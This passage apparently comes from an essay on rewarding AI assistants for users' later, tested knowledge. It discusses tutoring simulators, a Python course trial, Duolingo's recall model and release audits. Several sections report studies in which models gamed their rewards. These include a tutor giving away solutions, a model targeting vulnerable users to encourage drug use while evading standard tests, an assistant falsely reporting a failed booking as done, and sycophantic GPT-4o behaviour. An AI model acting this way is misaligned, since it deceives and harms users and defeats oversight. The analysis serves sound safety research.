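With λ = 0, only the simulated student's success counted, and the tutor learned to hand over the solution. The penalty largely fixed this because the researchers knew in advance what cheating would look like. But the student was still tested on the same problem it had just discussed, and it could still see the conversation. This resembles an open-book quiz, which was a poor guide to lasting knowledge in the trials with real people.

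More recent work has tried to make the simulated students more realistic. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates what a student knows from how the student talks, so that the researchers can vary ability and misconceptions. It rewards the tutor for teaching quality as well as correctness.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, trained their simulators on records of real learners in chess, English writing and mathematics. Their chess simulators predicted a particular player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when the researchers asked it to imitate the player. They then used a simulator to train a chess tutor. The tutor commented on a real player's mistake, the simulator chose a new move, and a chess engine measured the improvement. Competitive players rated the resulting tutor against two others:

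| Tutor | Free of misleading errors | Guidance (1–5) | Personalization (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The ratings are averages over 74 annotations from eight people. The StudentSim reward had two extra parts, one that penalized false descriptions of the board and one that favored the intended teaching style. The largest improvements were in accuracy and personalization, which those parts directly encouraged, so it isn't clear how much the simulated student contributed.

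A more serious problem with using these simulators to measure teaching is that they follow guidance too reliably. Yang and colleagues score a simulator's response to guidance by whether it reaches the correct answer, and the chess simulators did so 91% of the time. Real players often read good advice and still choose a bad move, so a simulator that almost always learns can't show which explanations fail. Yang and colleagues leave how students retain and forget knowledge to future work.

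The best evidence from real students comes from a system that adjusted the practice problems without changing the chatbot. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools for *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. All 770 students in the analysis had the same AI tutor. An algorithm picked the difficulty of each problem for a randomly chosen half, while the others got a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

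The algorithm estimated each student's starting level, speed of learning and highest attainable level. It updated these estimates using signals such as how many serious attempts a student needed and whether they asked the chatbot for explanations or just for answers. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems, chose the one with the best predicted performance, and gave the student the first problem in it.

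The students with adapted problems scored 0.15 SD higher (margin of error about 0.13) than the other group on a supervised written exam without devices. Beginners gained about 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, and the gain seemed to come from students spending more time and making more attempts.

The trial shows that a system can raise students' actual unaided scores by optimizing for predicted learning. But the algorithm could choose only among four levels of difficulty, so it had far less opportunity to exploit errors in its predictions than an assistant that can write anything. The exam was at the end of the course, so the trial doesn't show what students remembered months later.

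### When delayed recall did train a system

Duolingo, the language app, trained a system on real people's delayed recall a decade ago. When it launched in 2012, it scheduled reviews with a rule for flashcards. According to Duolingo's *How we learn how you learn*, one version of that rule doubles a word's half-life in memory after each correct answer and halves it after each mistake. Settles and Meeder (2016), in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, replaced the fixed rule with one that learns from data, called half-life regression. It assumes that the chance of recalling a word is

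*p = 2^(−t/h)*

where *t* is the number of days since the last practice and *h* is the half-life, the time it takes for the chance to fall to 50%. One student recalled the French word "étant" in four out of five exercises after a gap of 4.7 days, which implies a half-life of 4.7/log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 14.6 days. At the next session, 13.5 days later, the student got one out of two, implying 13.5 days. The model learned to predict half-lives from how often a student had seen a word, how often they had got it right or wrong, and which word it was.

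Settles and Meeder used 12.9 million records from two weeks of practice. On records their model had not seen, its predicted recall rate was off by 0.128 on average, compared with 0.235 for the old flashcard rule. The old rule was less accurate than predicting the overall average of 86% every time, which would have been off by 0.175.

Yet even with millions of records, the new model could hardly predict which words a student would forget. Its AUC was 0.538, and guessing would give 0.5. In a user study, the model increased daily engagement with Duolingo by 12%, but engagement doesn't measure how much people remembered.

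Duolingo's task was easier than the painkiller company's in several ways. Its users practise by taking memory tests, so collecting labels takes almost no extra work. Each result belongs to one word, so credit assignment is simple. The correct answers, such as the meaning of "étant", are rarely disputed. Most importantly, Duolingo trained the model to predict recall accurately, not to raise it. The app used the predictions to decide when to show a word, and nothing in the training would have taught the model to persuade users.

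### Rewarding later beliefs rewards influence

The main objection to training an assistant to improve what people believe later is that the training rewards any method of changing their minds in the right direction. Teachers also try to change what people believe, but most can't test thousands of methods and keep whichever works best, as training can.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when an AI system can change the person who judges it. In one example, a system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy material. Bob would rate this at −100 now, but at +100 each time after he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Over three steps, the ratings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system trained on Bob's ratings at each step will convert him. If only his final opinion of the whole episode counts, converting him is rewarded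 after a single step.

A delayed satisfaction rating is close to that final opinion, because users give it after the conversation has had time to change them. A belief test avoids part of this problem because the answer key stays the same whatever the user comes to think.

Carroll and colleagues call a fixed standard of this kind a privileged reward. They don't object to one that leads to good behavior, but someone has to choose it, and choosing well is hard. In the British study of political knowledge, the answer key's error about renewable energy probably did little more than make the results less clear. Training the assistant on the same key would have taught it to repeat the error to everyone who asked. On questions such as whether non-EU migration costs the British economy money, the assistant would learn to give users the test-writer's view. An old key could also keep rewarding advice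 after official guidance has changed.

The assistant could also learn to teach to the test. If the ten painkiller statements stayed the same, it might recite the maximum dose of paracetamol to someone who had asked whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood pressure tablets. That would raise the score without answering the user's question. Drawing questions from a large, changing bank makes this harder, and questions on new products give some reward for understanding. But training can still produce extreme behaviour when the reward allows it, as with the tutor that gave away solutions in nine out of ten conversations.

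Average scores also favor answers that work on easily persuaded users. Suppose 10% of users believe anything the assistant tells them confidently, and the rest ignore bare assertions. A confident one-line answer raises the later scores of the first group by 1 SD and does nothing for the others, for an average gain of 0.10 SD. A careful explanation raises everyone's score by 0.08 SD. Training would favor the one-line answer, although it helps far fewer users and doesn't make them any better at judging the next confident claim.

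A model trained on user ratings could learn to behave badly only with the users who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some users approved when the assistant encouraged harmful behavior such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognize them from clues in their background and encouraged them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language detected no difference from the original model.

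The obvious remedies worked only partly. In another setting, the assistant tried to book a trip and failed, but the user couldn't see the error, and the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but started talking users out of the trip. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the therapy model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harm.

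Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, some of which they designed to reward bad behavior. Their experiments therefore show that a model can learn in training to find and exploit such users, but not how common such users are.

### Immediate ratings reward influence too

The objection is not decisive, because training on immediate feedback also gives a model a reason to influence people, and most of the evidence for the danger comes from that kind of feedback. The models in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to manipulate users for ratings given during conversations of one or two exchanges. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant learned to mislead customers to please them immediately. The first users of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update liked it.

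OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April 2025 update, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would change how it collected feedback to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight. In a longer account a few days later, OpenAI added that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Measuring long-term satisfaction would catch flattering advice that users later regret following, but not if they never find out that the advice was wrong. Training on that measure would therefore reward the model for keeping them from finding out.

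Carroll and colleagues show that training a system on later results can make its influence on users better or worse. Clickbait, for example, gets more clicks today but reduces trust later, so a system trained to account for that loss will avoid it. However, training on later results can also reward slow kinds of persuasion that a system trained only on immediate results would never learn. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten exchanges, the training was too unstable to make the models more harmful, but better methods could change that.

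As a possible safeguard, Carroll and colleagues consider a rule that allows influence only if every version of the person, before and after, would prefer it to having no AI system at all. Teaching someone the maximum dose of paracetamol easily passes this test, because hardly anyone would later regret learning it. Changing someone's view on migration often does not pass. Applied strictly, the rule may forbid almost everything, but it is a sensible guide to which subjects to include in a reward signal.

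For plain facts with an independently checked answer key, the accuracy of users' later beliefs is a better training target than a thumbs-up, because the model gets no reward for leaving a user pleased but misinformed. The scores would still be noisy, and training would still reward the model for exploiting any weakness in the test. A company can get much of the benefit of delayed tests without training directly on the scores.

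### Less ambitious uses

| Use | What the delayed score decides | Pressure to exploit the test |
|---|---|---|
| Release check | Whether a finished version may replace the current one | Low |
| Choice between versions | Which of several finished versions to release | Low at first, rising with the number of versions |
| Correction to the reward model | How much certain features of a reply count in training | Moderate |
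| Held-out audit | Whether improvements on the other tests are real | Very low, if developers never tune to it |

A release check tests only whether a new version leaves people worse informed. With a pre-test, the company needs about 630 answers per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 0.1 SD if the two versions are equally good. This is fewer than the 801 needed to detect a gain of the same size, because the check has to rule out an error in only one direction. The company could run the check on a small group of users before the full release, and exempt urgent safety fixes from the three-week wait.

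Checking the accuracy of users' later beliefs only matters if a bad result can stop a release. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process when it approved the GPT-4o update. It has since committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when user trials look good. A fall in the accuracy of users' later beliefs would be a natural addition to those problems.

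Repeatedly choosing the version with the best score amounts to a slow form of training. If the company tested ten identical versions with 801 people each, the top scorer would, on average, look about 0.04 SD better than the average of all ten by luck. With a hundred versions, it would look about 0.06 SD better. The company should therefore test the winner again on new people and check that it didn't succeed by reciting the test answers.

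Developers can use delayed results in training by correcting the reward model, but the results then affect training only through a few numbers. Suppose the reward model gives extra credit for an assured tone because raters like it. Developers could randomly vary the tone of otherwise identical replies and test users later. If the assured version makes users more confident but no more accurate, developers can remove the extra credit. They could do the same for length, summaries and statements of uncertainty.

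This removes much of the noise, because every user in the trial contributes to one estimate instead of to a separate judgment of each reply. Ten such trials would cost about $160,000 at the earlier prices, far less than the $7 million for labelling individual comparisons. The surrogate index can also help, by giving more weight to early signals that have predicted later knowledge. But an assistant under training may learn to sound assured in a new way, which the correction doesn't cover, so the company would have to repeat the trials from time to time.

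A held-out audit checks whether gains on the company's own test extend to other questions. An outside body, such as a university, writes questions that the developers never see, including some on subjects that no other test covers. Suppose that after a year of corrections to the assistant, users' scores have risen by 0.30 SD on the company's questions but by only 0.05 SD on the audit. Unless the audit questions are much less sensitive to changes in users' knowledge, most of the apparent improvement is specific to the company's test.

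Developers will want to fix the problems the audit reveals. Once they use its results to change the assistant, they have begun to train on the audit, even if they never gave its questions to a reward model. The outside body should then write a new set of questions before the next audit.
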